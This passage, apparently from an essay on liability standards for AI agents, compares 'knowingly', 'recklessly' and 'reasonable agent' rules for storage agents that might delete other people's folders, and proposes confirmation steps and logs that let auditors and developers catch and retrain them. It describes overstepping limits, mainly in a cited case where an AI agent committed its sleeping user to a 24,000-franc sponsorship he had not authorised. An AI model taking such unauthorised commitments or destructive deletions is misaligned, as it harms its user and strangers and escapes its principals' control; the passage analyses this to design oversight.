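The table below applies three possible wordings to the storage agents. It uses the same illustrative thresholds as before, 0.95 for knowledge and 0.10 for a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In the last wording, foreseeing the harm means foreseeing at least a 10% risk of it.

| Do not destroy other people's property... | Overconfident (*c* = 0.02, *r* = 0.40) | Underconfident (*c* = 0.30, *r* = 0.01) | Well-calibrated (*c* = *r* = 0.40) | Who can apply it |
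|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never knowingly" | May delete | May delete | May delete | The agent when it acts; an auditor only by establishing *c* |
| "never recklessly" | May delete | May not delete, unless the evidence must also support its estimate | May not delete | The agent can apply the test of its own estimate; an auditor has to establish *c* |
| "never when a reasonable agent in its position would foresee the harm" | May not delete | May delete | May not delete | An auditor, from a record of the agent's evidence; the agent only as well as it judges that evidence |

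Only the last wording protects the stranger from the overconfident agent while letting the underconfident agent delete a folder that is almost certainly safe to delete. It is also the easiest to audit, because an auditor can work from what the agent had seen without knowing what it believed. The auditor should ideally judge the evidence before learning whether anybody lost their work, since hindsight can make a small risk look obvious.

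The agent is in a worse position because it can't compare its judgment with the correct one. At first, all three agents would behave just as they would under a recklessness rule based on their own estimates. An auditor applying the recklessness rule would find no breach and nothing to correct, but one applying the reasonable-agent rule would record the overconfident agent's deletion as a breach and could report another agent's caution as unnecessary. Developers could then retrain both.

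Developers can also protect the stranger before any audit by turning the standard into steps that don't depend on the agent's confidence. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers that includes verifying constraints, confirming actions with the user while the agent is working, and keeping detailed logs. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to approach people but not to commit him to such a payment. A requirement to confirm large payments would have stopped it, however sure it was of his wishes.

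A storage agent could have a similar requirement. Before deleting any folder with somebody else's name on it, the agent would have to look for a backup, message the apparent owner if there was none, and log the results. The overconfident agent could follow these steps even if it still believed the files were temporary data. An auditor could later use the log to estimate *r*.
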